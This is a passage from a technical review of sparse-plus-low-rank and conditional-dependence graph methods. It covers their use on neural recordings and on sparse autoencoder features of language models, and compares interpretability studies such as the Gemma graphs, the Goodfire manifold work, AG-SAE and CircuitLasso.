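If there are few direct edges, $K$ is sparse. The rank of $L$ is at most the number of hidden variables, but its entries are usually all non-zero, so the graph over the observed units alone is dense.

With loadings and noise variances of 1, $K = I$ for the hundred neurons, so it has no edges, and every entry of $L$ is $1/101$. These entries are small, but together they give $L$ an eigenvalue of 0.99, almost as large as the eigenvalues of $K$. A method that penalises eigenvalues can therefore detect a direction that a method working entry by entry misses.

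Chandrasekaran, Parrilo and Willsky (2012), in *Latent Variable Graphical Model Selection via Convex Optimization*, estimate both parts together. Given the sample covariance matrix $S$, they choose $K$ and $L$ to minimise

$$-\log\det(K-L) + \operatorname{tr}\big(S(K-L)\big) + \rho\Big(\gamma\sum_{i,j}|K_{ij}| + \operatorname{tr}L\Big),$$

where $K-L$ must be positive definite and $L$ can't have negative eigenvalues. The first two terms are the same Gaussian likelihood that the graphical lasso uses, with its sign reversed. The trace of $L$ is the sum of its eigenvalues, so penalising it sets some of them to exactly zero, as the lasso penalty does with entries of $K$. The problem is convex, so it has no false minima in which an algorithm could get stuck. Nor does the researcher have to specify the number of hidden variables, because the rank of the estimated $L$ supplies it.

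The setting $\gamma$ determines how many neurons must share a feature before the method treats it as a hidden variable. If $m$ neurons share a feature equally, either edges in $K$ or one direction in $L$ can describe their relations exactly. The direction has the smaller penalty when $m$ is larger than roughly $1/\gamma$, however strong the feature is. With $\gamma = 0.1$, the method would tend to treat a feature shared by a hundred neurons as a hidden variable and a feature shared by three neurons as a triangle of edges.

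Chandrasekaran and colleagues tried the method on 216 monthly stock returns for 84 companies. The fitted model had five hidden variables and 135 direct edges, and the strongest edges included those between AT&T and Verizon and between Apple and Dell. A graphical lasso without hidden variables had 646 edges and fitted the sample less well. Its divergence from the sample was 44.4, compared with 17.7 for the model with hidden variables. The better fit didn't come from extra flexibility, because the model with hidden variables had 639 parameters and the graphical lasso had 730. However, the researchers measured fit on the same returns they used for estimation.

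### When the two parts can be separated

Even with unlimited data, splitting $\Omega$ into $K$ and $L$ is not always possible. *Graphical Model Selection for Gaussian Conditional Random Fields* (Frot, Jostins and McVean, 2018) gives the example of a matrix with a single non-zero entry, which is both sparse and low-rank and so could belong to either part. The split requires that each hidden variable act on many units and that no unit have too many edges in the direct graph.

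Chandrasekaran and colleagues express this with two numbers, $\mu$ and $\xi$. $\mu$ measures how concentrated the direct edges are, and is at most the largest number of non-zero entries in any row of $K$. $\xi$ measures how concentrated the hidden variables are. It is on the order of $\sqrt{h/p}$ when $h$ hidden variables spread evenly over $p$ units, and reaches 1 when a hidden direction is aligned with a single unit. In the simplest version of the condition, the two parts are locally identifiable if $\mu\xi$ is below one half. The proof that the estimator works requires a smaller product, with a limit that depends on the covariance matrix. Under that stricter limit, the estimator finds the correct signs of all the entries in $K$ and the correct number of hidden variables with high probability, provided that there is enough data and that the weakest direct edge and the smallest non-zero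 eigenvalue of $L$ aren't too small.

Allowing for hidden variables requires much more data. Candès and Soltanolkotabi (2012), in *Discussion*, a comment published with the paper, put the requirement very roughly at $d^4p$ observations, where $d$ is the largest number of edges at any unit. Methods that assume no hidden variables need about $d^2\log p$. For 1,000 units with up to four edges each, and ignoring constants, that means 256,000 observations instead of about 110. They asked whether the extra data is needed even when nothing is hidden, which would be a disadvantage of allowing for hidden variables as a precaution. The requirement is less of a problem for language models than for stock returns, because a few hundred thousand tokens are easy to collect.

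In *Discussion*, another published comment, Ren and Zhou (2012) argued that the requirements were probably too strict. They proposed estimating a sparse precision matrix with a cut-off just high enough to remove the diffuse entries of $L$, then subtracting this estimate from the inverse of the sample covariance. Large eigenvalues in the remainder indicate hidden variables. Under their assumptions, direct edges need only have strengths of order $\sqrt{(\log p)/n}$, rather than $\sqrt{p/n}$. For $p = 1{,}000$ units and $n = 100{,}000$ tokens, these are about 0.008 and 0.1.

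In the test case, this procedure's thresholded matrix has no edges, but subtracting it from the full inverse leaves a remainder that contains the shared direction. The direction is lost only if one discards the remainder. The procedure requires a cut-off above the entries of $L$. Ren and Zhou's cut-off falls as the sample grows, so with enough data it would drop below these diffuse entries, and they would appear as edges.

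For some purposes, an accurate precision matrix matters more than an exactly correct list of edges. Meng, Eriksson and Hero (2014), in *Learning Latent Variable Gaussian Graphical Models*, proved that the total error of a closely related estimator shrinks at a rate of

$$\sqrt{\frac{(s + r_{\text{eff}}\,r)\log p}{n}},$$

where $s$ is the number of non-zero entries in $K$, $r$ is the number of hidden variables, and $r_{\text{eff}}$ is the total variance divided by the variance along the strongest direction. For an unstructured matrix, $p^2$ replaces the sum in brackets. In the test case, $s = 100$, $r = 1$ and $r_{\text{eff}} = 100/50.5 \approx 2$, so the sum is 102 instead of 10,000. Constants aside, the same accuracy would need about a hundredth of the tokens.

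Frot and colleagues extended the model to condition on measured variables that are not nodes in the graph, without assuming anything about how those variables are distributed. They used it to relate metabolites while conditioning on genetic variants. For an SAE, the measured variables could be the coordinates of the reconstruction error. Their algorithm can handle thousands of units, far fewer than a large SAE dictionary contains.

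### Subtracting principal components first

A simpler remedy is to subtract the leading principal components (the directions of greatest variance) from the activations and estimate the graph from what remains. In the test case, the leading component is the average of the neurons. Subtracting it lowers the plain correlation between neurons from 0.5 to −0.01, except for the pair with correlated noise, which still has a correlation of about 0.3. Plain correlations after this step therefore approximate direct edges and take little compute, and the shared direction is kept separately in the subtracted component.

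Subtracting the leading component barely changes partial correlations. Inverting a covariance matrix weights each principal direction by one over its variance, so the leading component already has the smallest weight. In the test case, subtracting it changes the partial correlations only from 0.0100 to 0.0101. Computing the second value requires a pseudo-inverse, because the remaining activations always sum to zero, which makes their covariance matrix singular. Adding a tiny constant to the diagonal instead drives every partial correlation towards −1, since each remaining activation equals minus the sum of the others.

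A large principal component can also arise without a hidden variable. Suppose a hundred units form a line in which neighbours correlate at 0.9 and no other pair has a direct edge. There is no hidden variable, but the leading component has about 18 times the variance of a single unit because the correlations along the line add up. Two units on opposite sides of the middle, each twenty places from it, have a plain correlation of only 0.015. Subtracting the component changes their correlation to −0.27. The sparse plus low-rank model doesn't need a hidden variable here, since the correct $K$ already describes the line with 99 edges.

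Meng and colleagues draw a similar contrast with robust principal component analysis, which splits a data matrix into low-rank and sparse parts. In the hidden-variable model, the covariance that remains after controlling for the hidden variables is $K^{-1}$, which is usually dense. Looking for a few large entries in it would therefore not find the direct edges.

### Evidence from brain recordings

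Yatsenko, Josić and colleagues (2015) tested the sparse plus low-rank model on real neurons in *Improved Estimation and Interpretation of Correlations in Neural Circuits*. They recorded nearly every cell in small volumes of the visual cortex at 27 sites in 14 sedated mice, with roughly 150 to 350 cells per site. The mice watched moving gratings, and the researchers analyzed how the cells' responses varied together when the same grating was repeated.

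Yatsenko and colleagues compared five estimates of the covariance matrix by how well each fitted held-out trials. The sparse plus low-rank estimate did best. The others were worse by the following median amounts:

| Estimate | Excess loss on held-out trials |
|---|---|
| Sample covariance | 0.039 |
| Direct edges only | 0.0059 |
| Hidden factors only | 0.0029 |
| Shrinkage of all covariances towards zero | 0.0016 |

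These differences were statistically reliable, but simple shrinkage, which assumes neither edges nor factors, achieved most of the improvement over the sample covariance. The authors caution that a model with the wrong structure can improve an estimate just by reducing noise. In their simulations, however, the estimator whose structure matched the true one performed best, even when Ising models generated the data.

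At one site with 292 cells, the estimate had 72 hidden variables and about 21 direct edges per cell. A graph with the same number of edges, made by linking the pairs with the strongest plain correlations, shared only 28% of those edges. At the five sites with the most edges, cells less than 25 micrometres apart were 3.2 times as likely to have a positive edge as cells more than 150 micrometres apart. This would be expected if the edges reflected local wiring, but the team didn't compare them with synapses, and they note that the penalty may exaggerate the effect of distance by removing weak edges.

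A comparison by Marraffini, Mahuas and colleagues (2026) is less encouraging for partial correlation. In *The Variance Brain Foundation Models Forgot*, they predicted people's cognitive scores from brain scans, using either plain or partial correlations between brain regions. They used 876 people from the AOMIC dataset and 955 from the Human Connectome Project (HCP), and divided the brain into regions in two ways, AAL and Schaefer. The table gives the correlation between predicted and actual scores. For the last column, they first reduced the signals to 80 dimensions chosen to preserve three-way dependence between regions.

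| Dataset and regions | Plain | Partial | Partial, 80 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AOMIC, 424 regions (AAL) | 0.303 | 0.296 | 0.237 |
| AOMIC, 400 regions (Schaefer) | 0.346 | 0.325 | 0.318 |
| HCP, 424 regions (AAL) | 0.393 | 0.235 | 0.341 |
| HCP, 400 regions (Schaefer) | 0.542 | 0.349 | 0.530 |

Partial correlation never did better than plain correlation, and on the HCP data it did much worse. Marraffini and colleagues attribute the losses to short scans, but the larger loss was on the longer recordings. The HCP recordings had 4,800 time points per person, while the AOMIC scans, where partial correlation lost little, had about 200 to 290.

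The HCP results fit the idea that broad shared fluctuations carry much of the information about cognition. If so, partial correlation would spread that information over some 80,000 or 90,000 weak edges, and controlling for fewer variables would concentrate it again. But the reduction to 80 dimensions made the AOMIC predictions worse, so this can't be the whole explanation. The experiment also measures only how well the correlations predict cognition, and partial correlations could predict it poorly yet still describe direct connections well.

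### Few hidden variables, many features

The main obstacle to using the sparse plus low-rank model on neurons is its assumption that $L$ has low rank. If no feature is a node, every feature is a hidden variable, and under superposition $L$ will generally have full rank.

The theory allows more than a few hidden variables. Chandrasekaran and colleagues show that their number can grow in proportion to the number of observed variables if each unit has a bounded number of direct edges, but the proportion has to be small enough to keep $\mu\xi$ low. Yatsenko and colleagues' example site had one hidden variable for every four cells, and $\mu\xi$ is at least about $21 \times \sqrt{72/292} \approx 10$, far above one half. The theory therefore doesn't guarantee that the division into edges and hidden variables is right, though it could be, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

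When there are more features than units, the method cannot detect most of the features. For the three features at 120 degrees, the best estimate has no edges and no hidden variables. Larger systems behave similarly. If a hundred neurons carry a thousand independent features in random directions, each with a variance of 1, the activations have a variance of between about 5 and 17 in every direction, and no single feature stands out. One further feature with a variance of 50 would be easy to detect. The method can therefore recover a few broad, strong directions, but it has to treat the combined effect of the many weaker features as noise or as spurious edges.

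The method can only partly recover even the strong features. Replacing the hidden variables with any invertible mixture of them, and adjusting $C$ and $M$ to match, leaves $L$ unchanged. If there are two broad features, the method can therefore find the plane they span but not their separate directions within it. Chandrasekaran and colleagues suggest factorising $L$ afterwards under a further assumption, such as sparse factors. An SAE can look for individual directions because it makes a similar assumption about activations.

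The model may therefore suit SAE features better than it suits neurons. Most of the features would already be nodes, and the hidden variables would be features the dictionary had missed, perhaps along with broad properties of the text such as its language or topic. A missed feature would fit the model well if it affected hundreds of dictionary entries, but would look like direct edges if it affected only three. The Gaussian assumption remains a problem, and Chandrasekaran and colleagues left open how to extend the method to other distributions. Yatsenko and colleagues' simulations with on/off units are mildly reassuring, but they used only 50 units, and SAE features are almost always inactive.

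## What graphs over SAE features have shown

Researchers have estimated conditional-dependence graphs over SAE features with the nodewise lasso and the Ising model. Neither method has a separate term for a direction on which many features load, so such a direction can appear only as ordinary edges between those features. The graphs contain groups of features with related meanings. It is less clear how much shared structure the graphs leave out, because researchers mostly checked whether the edges they found were real.

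### The Gemma graphs

One researcher applied the nodewise lasso to models ranging from GPT-2 small to Gemma 2 27B. The fullest results are for layer 10 of Gemma 2 27B, where the dictionary has about 131,000 features. The pipeline computes the correlation between every pair of features on a random sample of web text. For each feature, it makes a short list of the most strongly correlated features, keeping only those whose correlation is unlikely to be due to chance. A lasso regression then selects the feature's neighbours from this list. Two features share an edge only if each is selected as a neighbour of the other.

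The researcher repeated this on thirty samples. They also ran the pipeline on a copy of each sample with every feature's activations shuffled separately, to see how many edges arise by chance.

| Number of samples in which an edge appears | Edges, real data | Edges, shuffled data |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 204,609 | 196,273 |
| At least 2 | 57,047 | 1,981 |
| At least 3 | 31,429 | 110 |
| At least 5 | 15,165 | 1 |
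| At least 10 | 5,286 | 0 |
| At least 20 | 1,389 | 0 |
| All 30 | 302 | 0 |

Edges that appear only once are therefore worthless as evidence, but only about 3.5% of the 57,047 edges that appear at least twice should be due to chance. Counting only these repeated edges, each feature has 0.87 neighbours on average.

The researcher inspected only the 302 edges that appeared in every sample, which connect 227 features. Many of these features form tiny groups whose members have almost the same direction in the dictionary. Among the larger groups, one with nine features responds to possessive pronouns, another with nine to forms of "to be" followed by a description, and one with five to negations such as "not" and "didn't". The largest group has 98 features and is less coherent. Some parts deal with proper names or with "the" followed by a noun, while others mix technical jargon, legal language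 and code.

Across the graph's 57,047 edges, strength is only weakly related to the similarity of the two features' dictionary directions. The graph may therefore contain connections that the directions don't reveal. But noise in the estimated strengths would also weaken the relationship, so the result is hard to interpret without knowing how precise the estimates are.

The researcher calls the work a proof of concept. They warn that the activations aren't Gaussian, that the graph depends on the correlation screening, and that an edge can be stable across samples of the same text even if the features aren't faithful to the model. They describe the groups that survive in all thirty samples as mostly "linguistic backbone".

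*Conditional Dependence Structure in Sparse Autoencoder Features* uses a pipeline so similar that it probably comes from the same project. It screens candidates by their "support", presumably the tokens on which they fire, then applies the nodewise lasso and resampling as before. The paper compares graphs from general web text with graphs from WMDP-bio, biology material associated with a benchmark of hazardous knowledge. Some structure appears in both and some in only one.

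Comparing two corpora can partly control for topic. Suppose 1% of web text is about biology, and two features each fire independently on 10% of biology tokens and nowhere else. They correlate at 0.10 on web text because both depend on the topic. On biology text alone, the topic never changes, so their correlation is zero. An edge that appears in both corpora is therefore less likely to come from the topic, although it could still come from grammar, which varies in any text.

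The paper also reports that plain correlations don't explain the graphs well. This could be because the graphs separate direct relations from indirect ones, but it could also be because the lasso selects arbitrarily among equally good predictors. In the test case of a hundred neurons, every true correlation is 0.5, so they can't explain why the lasso selects 37 predictors and drops the other 62. Requiring edges to recur reduces this arbitrariness but doesn't remove it.

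### What the pipeline could miss

The screening step limits which edges the graph can contain. The sample had 200 activations per feature. If that means 200 tokens, a correlation must be about 0.34, or five standard errors from zero, to stand out among 131,000 candidates. The two biology features, with a correlation of 0.10, would almost never reach the lasso. A topic could link hundreds of features this weakly without producing any edges in the graph.

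Screening also changes the meaning of an edge, because the regression controls only for a feature's candidates. An edge then shows that two features are related given a short list of others, so a shared direction fades less, as it did when the graph covered ten neurons instead of a hundred. However, when all the features correlate equally with the target, sampling error largely determines which ones get onto the list.

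The effect of the stability rule depends on its threshold. In the test case with 1,000 tokens and no screening, the lasso selects a given predictor in about 37% of samples. Both regressions for a pair of neurons would select the other neuron in 14% to 37% of samples, depending on how closely the two regressions agree. A rule that keeps edges seen in at least two of thirty samples would keep more than 90% of the complete graph's edges, while a rule that requires all thirty would delete every edge.

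Limiting the number of candidates per feature makes even the lenient rule much stricter for large groups. If a thousand features share a direction equally and each can have only 20 candidates, a given pair passes the screen in at most 2% of samples. Even if the lasso kept every candidate, at most 12% of the pairs would appear at least twice in thirty samples.

The rule of thirty also favours common features. If each sample has 200 tokens, a feature would need to fire on about 2% of tokens, nearly twenty times the average rate, to have an even chance of firing at least once in every sample. This may be why the most stable groups concern pronouns, negation and forms of "to be", which occur in almost any text.

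Chance edges seem to be concentrated too. Each shuffled sample produced about 6,500 edges. If these had been spread evenly over all 8.6 billion pairs of features, only about two edges would have appeared in more than one sample, but 1,981 did. Many chance edges therefore come from a small part of the dictionary, probably the features that fire often enough to appear in most samples. A null count for the whole dictionary could then understate the share of chance edges among those features and overstate it elsewhere.

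The 57,047 edges are good evidence that SAE features depend on one another. But shuffling removes shared directions as well as direct edges, so the edges may reflect either direct relations between features or the remaining effects of common causes. The factor-preserving null model would help distinguish the two.

None of these steps would reveal a shared direction that the graph had lost. The groups' coherence wouldn't reveal one either, because small groups survive controlling for other units whether or not larger ones exist. Clarke and colleagues also found small, coherent clusters, without controlling for anything else.

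The graph's sparsity gives some evidence about larger groups. A hundred features that all correlate strongly with one another could produce thousands of recurring edges, so a graph of 57,047 edges probably doesn't contain many such groups. The sparsity is little evidence about features that share a direction only weakly.

### Features that share a curve

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, studies features that share a curve or surface instead of a single direction. The researchers call these shapes *manifolds*. They found that Llama 3.1 8B represents temperature, which varies continuously, along a curve. Years lie on a helix and colours on a bowl-shaped surface. When the researchers moved an activation along a manifold, the model's output changed smoothly, for instance in the words it used to describe a temperature.

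An SAE can represent a curve only with straight directions. The study distinguishes three ways it might do this, each with a different pattern of couplings in an Ising model of which features are active.

| Regime | Features that fire at a given point | Couplings within the group |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | The same small group at every point | Mostly positive |
| Shattering | One or a few, each covering its own stretch | Mostly negative |
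| Dilution | Overlapping parts of a large, redundant group | Mixed |

To summarise the signs for a group $G$ of features, the researchers define its *signed cohesion* as the average sign of its couplings,

$$\rho(G) = \frac{1}{\binom{|G|}{2}}\sum_{a<b}\operatorname{sign}(J_{ab}),$$

where the sum runs over all pairs in the group. It is near 1 for capture, near −1 for shattering and in between for dilution.

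Capture is harder than it appears from the table. By definition, the group can have at most as many features as the smallest flat space containing the curve has dimensions, which is two for a circle. Since SAE activations can't be negative, two features can trace a whole circle only if a constant offset keeps both of them positive. Tracing a circle centred on zero takes at least three features, such as three directions 120 degrees apart, with at most two needed at each point. An SAE that keeps as few features active as possible would then switch off at least one at every point, which could produce negative couplings in even the smallest group that can trace the circle.

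Couplings have a clear advantage over correlations for shattered curves. As with feature splitting, two rare features that never fire together barely correlate. But if each fires on 1% of a million tokens, independent features would fire together about a hundred times, so a count of zero is clear evidence that the two are dependent. A coupling measures dependence in log-odds, so it is strongly negative for such a pair. The researchers therefore group features by the size of their couplings and ignore the sign.

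A negative coupling could also come from absorption, which stops a general feature from firing with a specific one, or from controlling for a common effect, which can create a negative relation between unrelated features. An algorithm that ignores signs may group any of these pairs with the pieces of a curve.

The researchers first tested their method on artificial data. They made six versions of each of eight kinds of shape, including circles, spheres, helices and Möbius strips, and placed these 48 shapes at random orientations in a 128-dimensional space. Each artificial activation was the sum of one point from each of a few randomly chosen shapes (four in the evaluation data), with almost no noise. They trained SAEs with 512 features on two million such activations, allowing between 3 and 25 features to be active at once.

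SAEs came closest to capturing the shapes when about four features could be active. At higher limits, they spread each shape over redundant features. The Ising couplings worked best with a limit of 8 to 16 active features, where they divided the features into clear blocks that matched the shapes. At lower limits, different shapes shared features and the blocks were weak, and at much higher limits the blocks broke into fragments.

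The researchers trained five types of SAE on Llama 3.1 8B, using 500 million tokens, and found dilution, meaning that reconstructing a manifold well took many more features than the manifold has dimensions. In the case of calendar years, most SAEs had some features that fired on every tenth year, tracking the last digit, and others that tracked the decade.

Individual features differed considerably between SAEs, but the SAEs agreed closely when compared only on points from one manifold. The Goodfire researchers therefore argued that a single feature is not a stable object. However, *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2026) found that many features of small SAEs recur in all larger ones. If the Goodfire researchers are right, a graph's nodes could change from one SAE to the next while the underlying manifolds stayed the same.

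### Does an Ising model remove the effects of superposition?

According to the Goodfire study, its couplings remove, by construction, the indirect correlations that superposition induces. A small example supports this claim. Suppose feature A fires on 1% of tokens, and its direction overlaps with those of B and C, so that each mistakenly fires on half of A's tokens. On all other tokens, B and C each fire 1% of the time. Once A is accounted for, B and C fire independently of each other.

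B and C correlate at 0.16, although they are unrelated. Once we know whether A is on, B gives no further information about C, so their coupling is exactly zero. A's couplings with B and C are both 1.15. The Ising model has removed the false relation and kept the interference that caused it, which no comparison of B and C alone could do.

The argument holds only if A is a node in the graph. If A is missing from the dictionary, or the researcher leaves it out, the coupling between B and C rises to 0.70, more than half as strong as the couplings A would have had. An SAE always lacks some features, as its reconstruction error shows, so the model removes only interference from the features it includes.

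A's effect on B and C must also depend only on whether A is on. Suppose A is strong on half of its tokens and weak on the other half, and that B and C each fire on 90% of the strong ones and 10% of the weak ones. Among the tokens where A is on, B and C correlate at 0.64. The Ising model can't account for this correlation through A's strength, because it includes only whether A is on.

More importantly for shared structure, the model cannot distinguish unwanted interference from a group of features that represent the same thing. In both cases, other features help predict whether two features will fire, and controlling for those other features weakens the relation between the two, as in the earlier Ising example with a hundred units. Goodfire's redundant groups could therefore lose their couplings, much as pairs linked by interference do.

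The researchers partly acknowledge this problem. They expect captured and shattered manifolds to form well-defined communities in the graph, but they don't expect this of diluted manifolds, which their evidence suggests are the usual kind in trained SAEs. They call recovering manifolds from a finished SAE "a workaround, not a solution", and say it is possible but unreliable.

The artificial data don't settle whether couplings remove the effects of superposition. The study defines superposition as manifolds that together need more dimensions than the space has. If a line segment counts as one dimension, the 48 shapes don't meet this definition, because they need only 126 of the 128 available dimensions. They overlap because their orientations are random, even though the space has enough dimensions to keep them apart.

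The artificial data also do not include concepts that tend to occur together. The researchers chose the active shapes uniformly at random, so two shapes were slightly less likely than chance to appear in the same activation. The experiment therefore shows that couplings can group the features of one shape, but does not show whether they can separate those features from the features of related concepts. A harder version could use several hundred shapes and make some pairs appear together more often than others.

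### Couplings compared with simpler measures

The Goodfire researchers also compared Ising couplings with four simpler measures on Llama 3.1 8B. They took the three features that best described each of three manifolds (colours, days of the week and temperature), and checked whether each measure separated the nine features into the right groups. The measures were:

- the angle between the features' dictionary directions
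- the correlation between their activation strengths
- the probability that one fires given that the other does, called *conditional co-activation*
- pointwise mutual information, which compares how often two features fire together with how often they would by chance
- the Ising coupling.

Ising couplings and conditional co-activation gave the clearest groups, which dictionary directions and correlations failed to recover. Despite its name, conditional co-activation doesn't control for any features beyond the two being compared, so this result isn't evidence that controlling for other features helped.

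Both successful measures reduce activations to on or off. This could matter for features that share a curve, because one may grow stronger as another grows weaker. Suppose two features always fire together, on 1% of tokens, with strengths $t$ and $1-t$, where $t$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Across all tokens, their on/off states correlate perfectly, but their strengths correlate at only 0.50. A fairer comparison would include the plain correlation between on/off states, to separate the effect of ignoring strength from the effect of controlling for other features.

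The test was also small, with nine features forming only 36 pairs, nine of them within a group. Groups of three are too small to show whether couplings weaken in larger groups. The researchers also judged the measures by looking for clear blocks in a picture.

A shattered manifold would be a better test of what couplings add. If its features never fire together, their conditional co-activation is zero, but for rare features it is also close to zero between unrelated groups. This would make the group hard to find using conditional co-activation, while couplings could still show that its features fire together less often than expected by chance. Pointwise mutual information could also show this without controlling for anything, so the comparison would need to include it.

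In a search without labels on an SAE with 32,768 features, the couplings recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias. They also revealed a manifold that the researchers hadn't looked for, concerning measurement error and imprecision in scientific text. The method can therefore suggest new hypotheses, but nobody knows how many manifolds it missed, because there is no complete list to check against.

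### Learning the graph together with the features

*When Trees Are Not Enough* (Shen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses a method called AG-SAE to learn the graph while training the SAE. This is an alternative when a finished SAE spreads shared structure over too many features. The graph's edges run from broad "parent" features to more specific "child" features, and a child can have several parents. AG-SAE evaluates what each feature contributes once certain others are known, though it doesn't estimate partial correlations.

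To choose a child's parents, AG-SAE compares whole sets of candidates. The parents must all be active on most of the tokens where the child is, and their combined contribution to the reconstruction must resemble the child's. For child $c$ and parent set $P$, the method measures this resemblance by

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\big\|z_c d_c - \sum_{p\in P} z_p d_p\big\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|z_c d_c\|^2},$$

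where $z_i$ is a feature's activation, $d_i$ is its dictionary direction, and the averages cover tokens on which the child is active. The chosen set must beat its own subsets and other candidate sets by a margin. The child must also improve the reconstruction beyond what its parents achieve, which rules out mere copies.

During training, the graph is then used to adjust the features. Where a child has absorbed part of a parent's direction, AG-SAE moves that part back to the parent. It also adds features where the reconstruction error shows a persistent gap. It then re-estimates the graph and repeats the cycle until both the graph and the features converge.

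In an artificial test with 24 features, eight with no parents, eight with one and eight with two, AG-SAE found every feature and every correct parent set. It also rejected all 32 false parent sets designed to look plausible, including some based only on correlation. An ordinary SAE found all 24 features too, but it has no graph, so finding the features doesn't guarantee that a method will recover the relations among them.

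On layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B, the final graph had 30,720 features, of which 65% were isolated and 5.4% had more than one parent. Shen and colleagues compared it with a graph found by searching the same range of structures in an ordinary, already trained SAE. They tested whether each relation held on new text, whether the child added something to its parents, and whether a language model judged the relation meaningful from descriptions of the features. In AG-SAE's graph, 69.6% of relations passed all three tests, compared with 40.6% in the other graph.

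The first two tests favour AG-SAE somewhat because they resemble the criteria it optimises during training. The third test is more independent of those criteria, and AG-SAE's advantage on it was smaller. Among relations with several parents, 75% of AG-SAE's passed, compared with 58% of the finished SAE's. Among relations with one parent, 77% and 69% passed.

Shen and colleagues built two graphs from the same finished dictionary, choosing parent–child edges separately for the first and complete parent sets for the second. The share of multi-parent relations that held on new text was 35% in the first graph and 66% in the second. Since the dictionary was the same, the gain came entirely from evaluating the parents together.

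In their example of a learned relation, one parent responds to language about appeals in court, another to forms of the word "appeal", and a third to the parties in a lawsuit. The child responds to references to an appellant, and is active roughly when all three parents are. It was active on 442 of the 448 tokens where all three parents were active, and on 42 other tokens.

Such relations could mislead an ordinary conditional-dependence graph. In a simpler case, two independent parents have a child that fires exactly when both do. The parents are uncorrelated, but they are never both on when the child is off, so controlling for the child makes them look mutually exclusive and gives the graph a strong negative edge between them. AG-SAE avoids this by representing the relation as two parents with one child.

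AG-SAE can also represent a broad shared direction as one parent with many children, much like the earlier hub with ninety-nine neighbours. This works only if the dictionary contains a feature for that direction. Shen and colleagues didn't test whether the 65% of features without edges share some other direction.

### What controlling for other features adds

Conditional-dependence graphs over SAE features are useful only if they find something that simpler methods miss, and so far the evidence that they do is weak. On Gemma, the graphs' edges differ from plain correlations, but the results don't show that the edges are more informative. On Llama, a simpler measure separated the nine test features about as well as the couplings did.

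Plain co-activation can also find groups of features that matter to a model's output. In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues collected features that fire together on a handful of prompts. They found separate groups for concepts, such as a country, and for relations, such as "capital city". Removing a group changed the model's answers in predictable ways, and strengthening one could make the model answer as if the prompt had named a different concept or relation. Strengthening a concept group and a relation group together changed both parts of the answer. These results come from intervening on the features, whereas the edges in the Gemma and Llama graphs come only from observing which features fire.

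## From dependence graph to circuit

Describing a circuit means predicting how the model's output would change if someone altered one of its components. A dependence graph only records which units vary together when nobody intervenes. An edge belongs in a circuit only if one unit affects the other, but an edge in a dependence graph can also come from an unrecorded common cause or from controlling for a common effect.

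### Predicting later layers from earlier ones

Edges between causes of a common effect are the easiest to avoid. An undirected graph over several layers creates them by controlling for later units as well as earlier ones. A transformer computes its layers in a fixed order, so one can instead regress each unit only on units in earlier layers. The regression then never controls for an effect of the unit it predicts, and every edge has a direction.

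This kind of regression can still give weight to a feature that only correlates with a cause. Suppose features A and B each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8, and a later unit copies A but is unaffected by B. If the graph contains A exactly, the regression gives A a weight of 1 and B a weight of 0. If A is missing from the graph, B gets a weight of 0.8. If the graph contains A with added noise of variance 0.25, A gets 0.59 and B gets 0.33. SAE features are imperfect versions of the network's own features, so the noisy case is probably the usual one.

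An unrecorded cause can produce edges from units that have no influence on the target. Suppose a middle unit M equals A + U, where A is an earlier unit and U is an unrecorded feature, and a later unit Y equals U. Then Y = M − A, so the regression predicts Y perfectly with a weight of 1 on M and −1 on A, even though changing M or A would not change Y.

In *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation*, Song, Sun and colleagues give conditions under which observation alone determines directed relations between features. Each feature must have its own independent noise, at most one of these noise terms can be Gaussian, and the pattern of relations must be suitably sparse. Their theorem also assumes no more features than activation dimensions, which rules out superposition.

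### CircuitLasso

Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, use regressions on earlier layers to look for circuits. Their method, CircuitLasso, runs the model on a set of prompts and averages each unit's activation over the tokens of each prompt. The averages fill a matrix $X$ with one row per unit and one column per prompt. CircuitLasso then finds the matrix $A$ that minimises

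$$\|X - A^{\mathsf T}X\|_F^2 + \rho\sum_{i,j}|A_{ij}|.$$

The first term is the sum of squared prediction errors, and $A_{ij}$ is the weight of unit $i$ in the prediction of unit $j$. This weight must be zero unless the model computes $i$ before $j$. The model computes layers in order, and attention before the MLP within each layer. The constraint rules out cycles and makes CircuitLasso a nodewise lasso with only earlier units as predictors.

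Yin and colleagues treat the linear model as a stand-in for the network, use its weights to rank dependencies rather than measure causal effects, and accept that it omits some causes. They also argue that the penalty makes the graph conservative because it filters out weak dependencies. That is reasonable if weak dependencies are unimportant, but a direction shared by many units can consist entirely of weak ones.

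They tested the method on InterpBench, a collection of small transformers with known circuits. They used 16 synthetic tasks and one based on indirect object identification, which means completing a sentence such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a bag to" with the right name. They compared the method with edge attribution patching (EAP), which uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching each edge, and with EAP-ig, a more accurate variant. The structural Hamming distance in the table is the number of edges that must be added or removed to turn the recovered circuit into the true one.

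| Method | Mean distance, all 17 tasks | Seconds per task | False edges per synthetic task | Missed edges per synthetic task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CircuitLasso | 3.16 | 16.3 | 0.44 | 1.90 |
| EAP-ig | 2.98 | 49.1 | 0.54 | 1.65 |
| EAP | 3.61 | 33.7 | 0.85 | 2.23 |

CircuitLasso came close to EAP-ig and took a third of the time, mainly because it needs no backward pass through the model. A non-linear version had a slightly lower distance, 2.84, but took 3.7 times as long as the linear one.

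These distances are less impressive because the circuits are so small. The 16 synthetic circuits have between two and eight edges, with an average of 3.31, so a graph with no edges would also have a mean distance of 3.31. The mean distance was 2.34 for CircuitLasso, 2.19 for EAP-ig and 3.08 for EAP. CircuitLasso found about 40% of the edges in an average circuit, and none in four of the sixteen. Missed edges made up 81% of its errors. On the name-completion task, the overall averages imply about 16 errors each for CircuitLasso and EAP-ig but only about 12 for EAP, so the ranking may not hold for larger circuits.

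The prompts may also have helped. InterpBench supplies an original and an altered version of each prompt, and CircuitLasso used both. The altered versions change the information that a task depends on, which makes the effects of that information easier to see than in ordinary text.

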